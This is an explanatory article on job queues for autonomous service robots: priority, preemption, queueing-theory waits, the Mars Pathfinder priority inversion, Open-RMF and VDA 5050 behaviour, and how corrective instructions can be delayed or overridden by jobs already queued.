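# Job queues for autonomous robots and the risk that a queued job blocks or overrides later instructions

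## What is a robot's job queue, and what can go wrong in it?

A job queue is the list of accepted jobs waiting to run on a robot or a fleet of robots, together with the rule that picks which job runs next. Almost any robot that works for more than one person needs a queue. In a hospital, nurses, pharmacists and cleaners may all send jobs to the same few robots. Each robot can do roughly one job at a time, so most requests wait. Robots in warehouses, hotels, airports and restaurants work in much the same way.

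Waiting in the queue is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when someone needs the robot to change what it is doing, for example to make way for an urgent delivery, drop a job that no longer makes sense, or stay out of a room. A corrective instruction is a later instruction that changes, replaces or ends a job already accepted. If it joins the queue like any other job, it waits behind the work it is meant to correct.

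The field has no settled word for a job, meaning a unit of work given to a robot. The German car industry's interface standard, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), uses "order". Open-RMF, open-source software for running robots from several makers in one building, uses "task". The robot makers Bear Robotics and MiR use "mission". ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source libraries for programming robots, uses "goal", which Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) define as an action to be performed.

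The same words can also mean part of a job, or something else. In *isaac mission dispatch*, a program that sends work to robots, a mission is a series of tasks, so a task is only part of the job. In MiR's *Operating the robot*, an order is one active instance of a mission. In Bear Robotics' *Missions*, a goal is a place on the robot's map.

### From the request to the wheels

Suppose hospital staff ask for a disinfection round, in which a robot drives through several rooms and disinfects each in turn. The work can wait in queues at four levels.

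The request first reaches the fleet manager, the central software that assigns jobs to robots and coordinates their traffic. The fleet manager keeps a list of jobs that no robot has started, but robots don't necessarily do them in the order they arrived. In Open-RMF, according to OSRF's *Tasks in RMF*, a dispatcher invites each fleet to bid for a new job and awards it to, for example, the fleet that can finish soonest or at the lowest cost. The planner also adds battery-charging jobs that no person requested, and it may reorder jobs to save time overall. In *About RMF task messages queue structure* (2024), a user who had seen jobs run out of sequence asked whether this was normal and was told that it was.

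Once the fleet manager assigns a job to a robot, the robot stores it. A robot that follows the VDA standard holds one order at a time. Other robots keep their own queues. On Bear Robotics' machines, each queued mission starts as soon as the previous one succeeds, fails or is cancelled.

An Open-RMF task is a sequence of phases that the robot must go through in order, and each phase may contain several events, according to ROS Index. For cleaning jobs, which include disinfection, the software guides the robot to a starting point, triggers the cleaning routine, and then guides the robot to a holding place, according to OSRF's *Supported Tasks in RMF*. Most cleaning robots come with a ready-made routine for each zone. A long round may therefore look like a single step to the fleet manager, and whether the robot can stop partway depends on what its maker built into the routine.

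The lowest level holds a short run of movements that the robot's software has already computed and the motors are now carrying out. For a wheeled robot, this might be the next stretch of path around a bed. For an arm that runs on a vision-language-action model (a learned model that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements), it might be a short batch of arm positions. This level holds far less work than the others, but it is the last one before the robot moves.

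The levels matter because a change at one does not automatically reach those below it. Staff can cancel the disinfection round by deleting it from the fleet manager's list if the robot has not yet received it. If the robot already has the round, the deletion has no effect until a message relays it to the robot, whose software must then deal with the step in progress and the movements already computed.

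### Rules for waiting, and commands for not waiting

The simplest rule is first-come-first-served, where jobs run in the order they arrived. This rule is common on the robots themselves. According to MiR's *Robot interface Reference Guide* (2021), a MiR robot performs missions in the order people added them, though an operator can rearrange the queue.

Under a priority rule, each waiting job has a rank, and the highest-ranked job runs first. MiR's fleet software can rank missions this way. Open-RMF's basic scheme has two ranks, high and low (*Class BinaryPriorityScheme*). In *Dispatch Queue vs Direct Queue*, ItamarEliakim-R (2024) described a customer with several robots in a large facility who needed to re-rank jobs whenever urgent packages came in, even after the software had assigned those jobs to a fleet.

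A priority rule sorts only the jobs that are waiting. To deal with the job that is running, the system needs preemption, which means setting that job aside before it ends so that another can run. OSRF gives the example of a cleaning robot in a corridor that a time-critical delivery has to pass through. The software could interrupt the cleaning and send that robot aside until the delivery has gone through. Open-RMF's preemption function is called "interrupt", and ROS's *Class Task::Active* mentions fire alarms and code blues (a hospital's call for a patient in cardiac arrest) as reasons to use it. The function does not free the robot immediately, but sends back a signal once the job has reached an interruption point, a state in which other commands are acceptable. The spacing of interruption points within a job therefore affects how long another command has to wait.

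Three other commands sound similar and do different things.

- Pausing holds the job where it is, and the robot does nothing else in the meantime. A programmer's comment in ROS's *Program Listing for File Task.hpp* draws exactly this line between pausing and interrupting.
- Cancelling is a request to the robot's software to end the job in an orderly way. On a Bear Robotics machine the mission stops and the robot goes idle. In Open-RMF a cancelled job may run some further phases first, so that the robot can get rid of whatever it is carrying. There is a harsher command, "kill", that skips this and leaves the robot in a safe idle state with the load still on board.
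- Replacing puts a different job, or a different remainder of the job, in place of the old one. The fleet software helyOS makes this easier by splitting a job into small missions ("go to location", "take picture", "return to base"), so that a user can substitute the later ones while an earlier one runs.

These rules are design choices. ROS 2, for instance, has no standard rule for what should happen when several programs send jobs to the same robot function. Biggs and colleagues left that choice to the software that receives the jobs, so in practice its developer decides.

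In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) simulated robots serving real nursing requests from four inpatient floors of a Boston hospital. Each floor had nine robots, six for measuring vital signs and three for delivering medication. The planner uses priority without preemption. A new request with little time to spare can send jobs that robots have not yet started back to the pending list, but a robot keeps any job it has started until the job is done.

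This planner was compared with several others, including a plain queue that handles requests by release time. Both served all 93,072 requests in the test set before their deadlines, but the new planner had shorter waits, especially for the requests that waited longest. Some of that gain comes from forecasting demand rather than from the queue rule, so it is hard to say how much a better order of service helps on its own. Still, the result suggests that a hospital that only counts completed jobs could miss a queue that keeps urgent work waiting.

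Never interrupting a started job is probably a reasonable tradeoff when jobs are as short as a blood-pressure reading. It looks worse for long jobs, and worse still for jobs that get stuck. The simulation includes no stuck jobs because its robots are assumed to work without failures.

### A robot told to keep out of a ward

Suppose the disinfection round lasts 40 minutes, the robot is 5 minutes into it, and two more jobs of 10 minutes each are waiting. Staff now tell the robot to keep out of a certain ward. How long will it be before the instruction takes effect?

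| Rule | What has to happen first | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | The rest of the round (35 minutes) and both waiting jobs (20 minutes) | 55 minutes |
| Priority, no preemption | The rest of the round | 35 minutes |
| Priority and preemption, with an interruption point every 2 minutes | The stretch up to the next interruption point | At most 2 minutes |
| Emergency stop | Braking | The braking time |

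In general terms, let *r* be the time left in the running job, *s* the total length of the jobs waiting ahead, and *d* the longest gap between interruption points. The wait is *r* + *s* under first-come-first-served, *r* under priority without preemption, and at most *d* with preemption. (This supposes that no equally urgent instruction is already waiting, and that the running job does end.)

Each rule removes one source of delay. Giving the instruction top priority makes the length of the queue irrelevant, but staff must still wait for the running job to finish. If they had given the instruction just as the round began, they would have waited the full 40 minutes. With preemption, the length of the running job stops mattering too, and the wait depends only on how finely that job is divided.

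Whether 35 minutes is too long depends on where the robot is going. If its round reaches the off-limits ward 15 minutes from now, under priority without preemption the robot enters the ward, disinfects it and leaves before the instruction to keep out takes effect. That can be up to 20 minutes after the robot first went in. The log would show an urgent instruction at the head of the queue, carried out as soon as the rules allowed. With interruption points every 2 minutes, the instruction takes effect at least 13 minutes before the robot reaches the ward.

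The emergency stop, which halts the robot without going through the job queue, is the fastest option but also the crudest, because it does not send the robot anywhere else. If the robot is already in the ward when someone presses the button, it stays there. Pausing has the same drawback.

### Blocking, overriding and monopolising

Blocking means waiting for a less urgent job to finish or to release something it holds, as in the 35-minute wait behind the disinfection round. A blocked instruction is unchanged and will still take full effect, but late. Shorter jobs and more interruption points both reduce blocking.

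Interruption points do not prevent overriding, in which an earlier job makes a later instruction ineffective. Suppose the hospital robot has interruption points, and within 2 minutes it pauses its round and accepts the instruction to keep out of the ward. It might then resume the round from a stored list of rooms that still includes the ward, and drive in. Or one of the two waiting jobs might be a delivery to the ward, which takes the robot there half an hour later. In both cases, the robot accepted the instruction but did not apply it to the jobs it already had.

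Part of the trouble is that "keep out of the ward" is a lasting ban rather than a job, which ends and leaves the queue. Staff want the ban to apply to everything the robot does from now on, including work it accepted before the ban. The system must therefore be able to change stored jobs, and not every system can. Bear Robotics' *Mission* warns that pause and cancel commands work only on the current mission, and that sending one for a queued mission produces an error. The operator at least learns that the correction failed, but the mission stays in the queue unchanged.

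A job or user monopolises a robot by taking all of its time. This can happen even if no job is unusually long. A department that sends a steady stream of 5-minute, high-priority deliveries can keep a robot to itself all day. Everyone else's work then suffers starvation, which means it waits indefinitely because other jobs keep being served first. A scheme with only two priority ranks offers little protection, because once every department marks its work "high", the ranks no longer distinguish between jobs.

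A single job can also hold up the jobs behind it if nothing guarantees that it will end. Bear Robotics' serving robots have a patrol mission that loops continuously until people have removed all the weight from the robot. If a plate stays on the tray, the patrol continues, and missions queued behind it do not start unless someone cancels or finishes it. Open-RMF has a comparable job, a shuttle between two points, but the user sets the number of loops when submitting it. The job may still run for a long time, but the fleet manager can plan around its end.

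## How can a low-priority job hold up a high-priority one?

Even if every job eventually ends, an urgent job may have to wait for lower-priority work that is already under way. This delay is at most the longest stretch of lower-priority work that the robot cannot interrupt, which for the disinfection round was 40 minutes without preemption and 2 minutes with it. An urgent job waits through at most one such stretch, because it runs as soon as the stretch ends unless other urgent jobs are ahead of it.

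The bound is a poor guide to the typical wait, which also depends on how often urgent jobs arrive during long ones.

### The average wait for an urgent job

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the average wait when a single robot never interrupts a job and jobs arrive at random, independently of one another. Virtamo derives it in a few steps in the lecture notes *Priority queues*.

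An urgent job that has just arrived must first wait for the rest of whatever job the robot is doing. Call the average length of this remainder W₀, counting it as zero when the robot is idle. The new job must also wait for any urgent jobs already in line. If W₁ is the average wait of an urgent job, and ρ₁ is the share of the robot's time that urgent jobs take up, the work in that line averages ρ₁W₁. (The average number of jobs in a line equals their arrival rate times their average wait. Multiplying by the length of a job gives the amount of work, and the arrival rate times the length is ρ₁.) So

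W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges to W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁).

Suppose the hospital robot gets an average of one 2-minute urgent job and one 40-minute routine job an hour. It spends two thirds of its time on routine jobs, and when an urgent job arrives during one of them, the routine job has an average of 20 minutes left. This contributes 13.3 minutes to W₀, and the urgent jobs add about 2 seconds. W₀ is then about 13.4 minutes and ρ₁ is 2/60, so the average wait for an urgent job is 13.8 minutes.

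If the robot can leave a routine job every 2 minutes, the current stretch has an average of 1 minute left when an urgent job arrives, instead of 20. W₀ drops to 0.7 minutes, and the wait drops to about the same.

The same method shows what this costs the routine jobs:

| Rule | Urgent job: average wait | Routine job: average time from request to completion |
|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 44.6 minutes | 84.6 minutes |
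| Priority, no preemption | 13.8 minutes | 86.1 minutes |
| Priority and preemption, with an interruption point every 2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 87.4 minutes |

If the robot loses no time when it leaves a job and comes back to it, urgent jobs gain almost 44 minutes and routine jobs lose less than 3. The difference is this large because urgent jobs take up so little of the robot's time. According to a theorem of Leonard Kleinrock's that Virtamo sets out, if you multiply each rank's average wait by its share of the robot's time and add up the results, the total is the same for every order of service, as long as no job is interrupted. Routine jobs here take 20 times as much of the robot's time as urgent ones, so when priority saves each urgent job about 31 minutes, it adds only about 1.5 minutes to each routine job's wait. The same imbalance harms the urgent jobs if someone gets the ranks wrong.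 With the 40-minute jobs on top, the 2-minute jobs would wait about 134 minutes.

Long jobs delay urgent ones more than their share of the work suggests. A 40-minute job is twice as likely as a 20-minute job to be running when an urgent job arrives, and on average it then has twice as much left to run. W₀ therefore depends on the square of the job length. If the hospital split its hourly routine job into two separate 20-minute jobs, the robot would do the same amount of work, but urgent jobs would wait an average of 6.9 minutes instead of 13.8. The wait also grows when job lengths are uneven, so the hospital can't calculate it from the average length alone. If half the routine jobs took 10 minutes and half took 70, the average length would still be 40 minutes, but urgent jobs would wait 21.6 minutes.

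This analysis covers one robot, and Virtamo warns that it does not extend easily to several servers. In a fleet, an urgent job can go to whichever suitable robot comes free first, so it will usually wait less. But robots in a fleet often share a single lift or narrow corridor, and the queue for that lift or corridor again has a single server.

### When the lowest rank starves

Priority does not add any capacity. Under priority without preemption, the average wait of a routine job is

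W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of the robot's time that all jobs take up together. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

If there is still one 40-minute routine job an hour but the number of 2-minute urgent jobs rises to eight, the robot is busy 56 minutes out of 60. Urgent jobs wait 18.5 minutes on average, and routine jobs wait more than four and a half hours. At ten urgent jobs an hour, ρ reaches 1 and the routine queue no longer settles at any length. At twelve, the robot has 36 minutes an hour left for 40 minutes of routine work, so the backlog grows by 4 minutes every hour and the expected wait gets longer with each new routine job. At thirty, urgent jobs fill the whole hour and routine jobs hardly ever start.

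This is easy to miss because the urgent jobs' average wait rises only from 18.5 to about 21 minutes as the rate goes from eight to twelve an hour, while the routine queue goes from slow to unworkable. With more than two ranks, one can find the breaking point by adding up the share of time each rank needs, starting from the top. The rank at which the total reaches 1 starves, along with every rank below it, unless the scheduler softens strict priority, for example with ageing (raising a job's rank as it waits) or quotas.

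### Priority inversion on Mars

So far, the low-priority job holding up the others has still been making progress. The wait can become much longer if that job also stops, which can happen when jobs share something that only one of them may use at a time.

Software usually protects a shared resource with a lock. A job takes the lock, uses the resource and then releases the lock, and any other job that needs the resource has to wait. If a low-priority job holds the lock when a high-priority job needs it, the high-priority job should have to wait only until the low-priority job has finished with the resource. But a middle-priority job that doesn't need the lock can preempt the low-priority job, which then can't release the lock. In this situation, called priority inversion, the high-priority job is in effect waiting for the middle-priority job and any others like it.

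The best-known case occurred on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander that reached Mars in July 1997. A few days into the mission, its computer began resetting itself. Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, explained the fault in *What really happened on Mars?*

A single processor ran all of the lander's software tasks. One of them, the bus scheduler, set up the exchange of data with the instruments eight times a second, and ranked above everything except one task of the operating system. A distribution task, also near the top, collected the results of each exchange and passed them on. The weather task, which handled readings from the meteorological instrument, was close to the bottom. The failure went as follows:

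1. The weather task took a lock that the operating system uses when tasks wait for messages.
2. Before it could release the lock, several middle-priority tasks preempted it.
3. The distribution task had new weather data to deliver. It needed the same lock, so it had to wait.
4. More middle-priority tasks ran. They outranked the weather task, which got no processor time and went on holding the lock.
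5. The bus scheduler started its next cycle, detected that the distribution task had missed its deadline, and reset the computer.

A reset ended the activities that ground controllers had commanded, and the lander did not do the rest of that day's work until the next day. *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), a widely forwarded summary of a conference talk, reported that the resets also lost data. Reeves, who was in a better position to know and wrote partly to correct that summary, wrote that the data the lander had already collected survived.

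Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth in under 18 hours. They fixed it by switching on an option called priority inheritance for the lock, which the operating system's maker had left off by default to save processor time. The option was a global setting, so they could not easily change this lock without changing all others of its kind. They tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

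The team had seen the problem before landing, but couldn't reproduce it and had more pressing work on the landing software. It appeared only when the lander was collecting weather data while the middle-priority tasks were very busy. The team had tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. Tests of robot fleets could easily miss the problem in the same way, since middle-priority jobs are unlikely to interfere in a trial with two or three robots and a light load.

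### What priority inheritance guarantees

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) describes the remedy. If a job holds a lock that a higher-priority job needs, it runs at the higher job's priority until it releases the lock. Priority also passes along a chain, so if a low-priority job blocks a medium-priority one that blocks a high-priority one, the low-priority job runs at the high priority.

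With priority inheritance, Pathfinder's weather task would have run at the distribution task's priority as soon as the distribution task started waiting for the lock. The middle-priority tasks could not have preempted the weather task, so it would have released the lock soon afterwards. The drawback is that middle-priority jobs sometimes have to wait for a low-priority job even though they don't need the lock.

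With priority inheritance, the time a high-priority job spends blocked no longer depends on how many middle-priority jobs arrive. Sha and colleagues proved that if *n* lower-priority jobs could block it through *m* locks, it waits for at most the smaller of *n* and *m* critical sections (the parts of a job during which it holds a lock). With three lower-priority jobs and four locks, it waits for at most three critical sections.

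Even with priority inheritance, a high-priority job can wait a long time if the critical sections are long, because it may have to wait for one lock after another. Inheritance also does not prevent deadlock, in which jobs wait for each other in a circle. Suppose a low-priority job holds lock B, and a high-priority job preempts it and takes lock A. If each then needs the other's lock, neither can continue, even if the priority of one is raised.

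The original rules also have a gap. A job that releases a lock returns to the rank it had when it took that lock. Suppose a low-priority job takes lock A and then lock B, and an urgent job then starts waiting for A. When the low-priority job releases B, it drops back to its old rank even though it still holds A, and the inversion can happen again. A safer rule would keep the job at the rank of the most urgent job still waiting for anything it holds.

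Sha and colleagues also proposed a stricter scheme, the priority ceiling protocol. Each lock gets a ceiling, the priority of the highest-priority job that may ever use it. A job may take a free lock only if its priority is above the ceilings of all locks that other jobs hold. This rules out deadlock and cuts the worst-case wait to a single critical section. But a job sometimes has to wait for a lock that nobody is using, and designers need to know beforehand which jobs might use which locks. That requirement is reasonable for a spacecraft, but perhaps less so for a hospital where staff make up new jobs every day.

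### Robots that hold corridors and lifts

A robot in a narrow corridor holds something like a lock, because no other robot can use the corridor until it leaves. A middle-priority robot can keep it there by taking the floor space it needs to get out, even though each robot has its own motors and they don't compete for processor time as software tasks on a shared processor do. Suppose a cleaning robot is in the corridor, an urgent delivery is waiting behind it, and a stream of middle-priority robots keeps crossing the junction ahead. If those robots outrank the cleaner, it has to wait for them, which also holds up the urgent delivery.

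Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), a method for planning the movements of many robots, deals with this case. As *winPIBT* (2019) describes it, the robots choose their next locations in order of rank. If a low-priority robot is standing in the location a higher-priority one has chosen, it borrows the higher rank and chooses next, so that it can move away before robots of middle rank take the free space. It may in turn displace another robot, which then borrows the rank too. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, it reports the move as invalid, and the robot behind it must try a different location.

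According to *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020), the top-ranked robot can always move to its preferred neighbouring location if the map is biconnected, meaning that losing any single location would not cut the map in two. Many buildings don't meet this condition because they have a ward with dead-end rooms off one corridor, or a floor that robots can reach only by one lift. In each step, PIBT also gives the top robot its preferred move even if that delays all the others, and *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) reports that the overall result can be arbitrarily bad.

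Open-RMF takes a simpler approach. The people who draw a building's map can put locations and lanes into a "mutex group", a zone that only one robot may occupy at a time. Robots get these zone locks first come, first served, according to Open-RMF's *Navigation Graph Strategies*. Lifts work the same way by default, as a maintainer confirmed in *Lift session issues* when cwrx777 asked which of two waiting robots gets the lift. So an urgent delivery may go to the head of the fleet manager's queue, set off at once, and then wait at the lift behind every robot that asked for it earlier. Operators can instead write a program that assigns the lift by other rules.

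Deadlocks also occur. cwrx777 reported one in which a robot held the lift but could not reach it, because a second robot had pushed it aside and was standing at the entrance, waiting for the lift. Open-RMF's guide describes another. Robots A and B need to leave separate rooms, robot C is waiting outside to enter B's room, and all three need the same small crossing. If C locks the crossing first, A and B can't come out, and C can't go in because B is still there. Priority inheritance would not help, since B can't leave at any priority while C holds the crossing. The guide's solution is to close the lane into a room while the room is occupied, so that C can't lock the crossing too early. As in the priority ceiling protocol, a robot may have to wait for a space even though it is free, because of what another robot holds.

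### When the robot holding the lock breaks down

Priority inheritance works by letting the job that holds a lock finish sooner. Sha and colleagues assume that every job releases its locks by the time it ends. A robot with a jammed wheel or a dead battery violates that assumption, and raising its priority will not make it move. PIBT can send other robots around it if there is another route, but not if it has broken down in the only lift.

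Rare breakdowns can account for most of the average wait because the formula squares the length of each job. In the earlier example, a single robot gets one urgent and one routine job an hour. If one routine job in a hundred gets stuck and occupies the robot for 8 hours, the average wait of an urgent job rises from 13.8 to about 33.6 minutes. With interruption points every 2 minutes in all the other jobs, it rises from 0.7 to about 20.6 minutes, since a stuck robot never reaches its next interruption point. The same arithmetic applies to a lift with a broken-down robot inside. Once jobs are finely divided, a hospital probably gains more from clearing breakdowns quickly than from dividing the jobs further.

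In Open-RMF, operators can take a broken robot out of service ("decommission" it) and reassign its waiting jobs to other robots, but they can't reassign the job it has already started. A maintainer explains in *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* (alex-roba, 2025) that the software cannot determine in general what transferring a started job would involve. If the robot has already picked up its load, for example, the replacement might need to fetch another one or wait for a person to bring the original.

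The decommissioned robot also keeps any zone lock it held until someone releases the lock by hand. In *Gracefully add and remove robots*, DDDWY (2024) asked whether the lock would be released automatically, and a maintainer answered that the software has no way to determine when that would be safe. DDDWY wanted a simple rule that a robot loses its locks when it goes offline. But an offline robot may well still be standing in the corridor, and the next robot would then drive in and get stuck behind it or hit it.

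Open-RMF does, however, release a lock held by a working robot that has no job. In *Mutex group is released when robot is not performing task* (cwrx777, 2024), a user noticed that the software takes the lock away about 10 seconds after the job ends, and objected that the robot might still be in the zone. A maintainer replied that the robot might never receive another job, which would leave the zone locked forever, and that such a lock is more likely to be a mistake than intentional. The recommended precaution is to have robots park out of the way after each job. If someone cancels a robot's job, the robot keeps its lock until it has moved out of the zone.

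Both choices are guesses about whether the robot is physically in the zone. If the software releases the lock too early, the robot is still in the zone without a lock, and if it waits too long, the zone may stay locked after the robot has left. The second error can happen without any breakdown. The maintainer who answered cwrx777's questions about lifts pointed out that Wi-Fi often fails as robots leave a lift, so the software may still record a robot as inside. Open-RMF's developers have since worked on both problems. The *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* (2025) lists a function for releasing zone locks by hand in June 2024 and a timeout before the automatic release of a lift in November 2024.

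The VDA standard has a zone type that a robot may enter only with the fleet manager's permission, which can have an expiry time. If the permission expires while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the zone is set up. By default it stops, so it keeps blocking the zone. Leaving would clear the zone, but the robot must still be able to drive. The fleet manager can also revoke a permission early, but it must treat the permission as valid until the robot acknowledges the change, which a robot without power can't do. The standard doesn't cover how to rank robots or resolve a deadlock.

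Priority inheritance still seems partly useful when a robot breaks down, because the job of removing the robot can inherit the higher rank even though the robot can't use it. If an urgent delivery is waiting for a lift blocked by a broken robot, the request to tow the robot or the alert to a technician should get the delivery's rank instead of joining the maintenance queue as a routine repair. Whoever clears the zone can also confirm that it is empty, and the software needs that confirmation before it can safely release the lock.

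## What happens when a new order reaches a busy robot?

An urgent job can be first in the fleet manager's list, with every lift free, and still reach a robot that is busy with another job. The robot's software can refuse the new job, keep it for later, replace the current job with it, or try to run both. Systems differ in which of these they do, and this choice determines how soon a corrective instruction takes effect, if at all.

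### Released and planned routes in VDA 5050

VDA's interface standard, VDA 5050, reached version 3.0.0 in March 2026. An order lists points on the map, the stretches between them, and actions to perform along the way, such as picking up a load. It has no priority field, so nothing in the order marks an emergency delivery as more urgent than a cleaning round.

An order can have two parts. The "base" is the part of the route the fleet manager has released, so the robot may drive it. The "horizon" is the part the fleet manager has planned but not yet released. The robot stops at the last point of the base, called the "decision point", unless the fleet manager has released more of the route by then.

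The fleet manager can change the horizon at any time, but not the base. Messages over a wireless network may arrive late or not at all, so the fleet manager can't reliably track how far the robot has got. Under the standard, it must therefore treat the base as already completed.

VDA illustrates an update with an order numbered 1234:

1. The fleet manager sends the order with five points. It has released f, d and g, and has only planned b and h.
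2. The robot sets off through f and d towards g, its decision point.
3. Before the robot gets to g, the fleet manager sends update 1 of order 1234. This lists g again, releases b and h, and adds a planned point, i.
4. The robot checks that the order number matches, that the update number has gone up, and that the update begins at its own decision point. It then adds the new points to its route.

Repeating g lets the robot detect a missing message. If update 1 were lost, update 2 would begin at h, and the robot would reject it because its own base still ended at g.

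Suppose the hospital robot must now keep out of a ward, and b is the first room in that ward. At step 3, the fleet manager could send g followed by a room in another ward, and the robot would change its route without slowing down. The off-limits rooms disappear from the robot's copy of the order, so the fleet manager has to keep a record of them if a robot is to disinfect them later.

This works only while the ward is still in the horizon. In the earlier example, the robot was 15 minutes from the ward when staff told it to keep out. If the fleet manager releases each part of the route 5 minutes before the robot reaches it, the manager has 10 minutes to change the plan. But the standard also allows an order with no horizon. If the fleet manager releases the whole round at the start, every room is in the base, and an update can't remove any of them.

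The length of the base also matters when the network fails, because a robot that loses its connection carries on to the last released point and no message can reach it. It works for up to 5 more minutes with a 5-minute base, but for another 35 if the whole round has been released. With a short base, the robot has to stop whenever an update is late, although it can ask for more route when it is running short. A hospital with patchy Wi-Fi may therefore be tempted to release long routes, which are the hardest to correct.

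Software faults can also block updates. When the fleet manager repeats the decision point, it must also repeat any action attached to it. In Open Logistics Foundation's *Stitching node with action throwing error*, a user of a software library for the standard reported that the library rejected such updates because it treated the repeated action as a duplicate. The example dates from September 2024 and uses an older version of the standard. On a disinfection round, where the robot performs an action in every room, this fault could block any update that begins at a room, including one that removes a ward.

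### When the robot refuses a different order

An update carries the number of the order the robot already has. If the fleet manager sends an order with a different number, the robot may accept it only when idle, meaning it has no route left and all its actions have finished or failed. Otherwise it rejects the new order, reports an error of type OTHER_ORDER_ACTIVE, and continues with the old order.

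Operators could easily overlook this report. The standard has four levels of error, and a refused order gets the lowest, "warning", which is for issues that need no immediate attention. That level makes sense because the robot is working normally, but the refused order may have been a correction. The robot does not keep refused orders, so the fleet manager has to send the order again.

Even without a warning, the robot may not have accepted the order. The standard's method for sending orders does not guarantee delivery, and an order that never arrives produces no warning. The fleet manager needs to check that the robot's status messages contain the new order number.

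The fleet manager must end the current order before the robot will accept a different one. It can do this directly with a cancel command, but the command can fail or take time. It can also send an update that deletes the horizon, so that the order ends at the decision point and the robot becomes idle there. With a 5-minute base, this frees the robot within about 5 minutes. Withholding further updates doesn't work, because a robot that has stopped at its decision point with some horizon left still counts as busy.

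If the fleet manager ends the disinfection round early for an urgent delivery, the robot doesn't go back to the round afterwards. Once the robot has accepted the delivery, only the fleet manager still has a record of the remaining rooms, and it must send them as a new order.

A failed job can block new orders in the same way. A robot that arrives to pick up a load and finds nothing there reports a critical error and stops driving. Under the standard, it must never clear its order because of an error, however serious. The standard describes such a robot as able to take new orders, but a robot with an active order refuses different ones, so the fleet manager presumably has to cancel the failed order first.

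Staff may also take over a robot by hand, for example from its control panel. Whether the robot keeps its order then depends on the operating mode. In the standard's "manual" mode, the robot clears its order at once. In "intervened" mode, it keeps the order and continues with it when someone switches the robot directly back to automatic. If a nurse moved the robot out of the ward in intervened mode, it could drive back in a few minutes later.

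Version 3.0.0 supports zones, which suit a lasting ban better than an order does. VDA (2026) described these zones, which include restricted areas, as being for robots that plan their own routes. The fleet manager can send a robot a set of zones and switch it on with a command separate from the order. A robot that enters a blocked zone reports a critical error, which means it must stop driving. Because the zones don't belong to any one order, the ban should also cover the two jobs waiting behind the disinfection round.

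The fleet manager would still have to take the ward out of the round. Otherwise the robot would probably report that it can't reach one of its points and stand still with the order unfinished. Support for zones is also optional, so a hospital can't assume all its robots have it.

### Open-RMF's two queues

VDA's standard assumes that one central controller commands all the robots. Open-RMF instead acts as a kind of broker between fleets that may have separate managers, as a post in *Vda5050* explains. Jobs can reach an Open-RMF robot in two ways. A dispatched job goes to the fleet that wins the bidding, and a planner then decides which robot does it and when. The person or program that requests a direct job also chooses the robot.

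Each kind of job has its own queue, and a robot runs dispatched jobs only when it has no direct jobs waiting. According to ItamarEliakim-R, priority does not change this order, so a routine direct job runs before an urgent dispatched one.

The planner also does not reorder direct jobs. In *About RMF task messages queue structure*, a maintainer recommended direct requests for anyone who needs jobs to run in a set order.

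Neither queue interrupts the job that is already running. Suppose the hospital's robot has 35 minutes of its round left, with two dispatched jobs of 10 minutes each waiting, and staff want to send it to a holding place away from the ward. If they send this as a direct job, it goes ahead of both waiting jobs and starts after 35 minutes. If they dispatch it with high priority, the planner may also put it first. But if the pharmacy had sent the two waiting jobs directly, the dispatched job would wait at least 55 minutes whatever its priority. Any direct jobs that arrived later would also go ahead of it, so even a high-priority dispatched job could wait indefinitely.

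A direct job displaces very little work. The robot still completes its round, and the dispatched jobs stay in their queue, where the planner may be able to reassign them to another robot. This also makes a direct job a weak correction, because the round still includes the ward.

### Who decides the order?

ItamarEliakim-R had a customer who needed to re-rank jobs for urgent packages, and in August 2024 proposed merging the two queues into one sorted by priority and marking the jobs that a particular robot has to do. High-priority dispatched jobs would then run before routine direct ones.

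One maintainer answered that the existing priority scheme could not support this. With only two ranks, the planner can't keep direct jobs in the exact order their requesters chose while fitting dispatched jobs around them. The separate queue also guarantees that a job someone sends directly will run next, even if dispatched jobs are waiting.

Another maintainer advised against using both kinds of job in the same system and asked what the "source of truth" for their order should be. The planner orders dispatched jobs to minimise a cost function, while people who send direct jobs choose the order themselves. Neither method determines which kind should come first when both are waiting for the same robot, so the developers adopted a fixed rule.

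ItamarEliakim-R proposes choosing the next job by priority, which would stop routine direct jobs from holding up an urgent package. But someone who sent a direct job could then no longer be sure that it would run next. That guarantee seems worth keeping for corrective instructions, provided that staff reserve direct jobs for them. If every department sends its routine deliveries directly, a direct correction will have to compete with them.

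### What has changed since 2024

The two queues still appear to be separate. The package's changelog lists no merger up to May 2025, and ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter_python* (2026), which covers the related Python package, lists none up to February 2026. In November 2024, Open-RMF began to fill in the priority in its job records and check that it is valid. This makes priorities easier to see but does not change which queue runs first.

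Developers have also worked on how the planner chooses a robot. By default it picks the one that it expects to finish the job soonest, even if that robot is busy. kjchee (2025) proposed choosing the robot with the lowest cost, where

cost = finish time + battery penalty + busy penalty.

The weights express both penalties in seconds of robot time. When kjchee sent two jobs to a simulated office under the default rule, the nearer robot got both. With a busy penalty of 60, the second job went to an idle robot farther away. At this setting, if the batteries are equally full, the planner chooses an idle robot over a busy one even if the idle robot would finish up to 60 seconds later.

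Favouring idle robots looks like a good choice for urgent jobs, because the expected finish time on a busy robot is only a forecast and will be badly wrong if the running job gets stuck. However, the proposed formula does not include urgency. A maintainer who reviewed the proposal doubted that favouring idle robots was the best way to keep a fleet well used, but was willing to accept it as an option. The proposal was still under review in December 2025.

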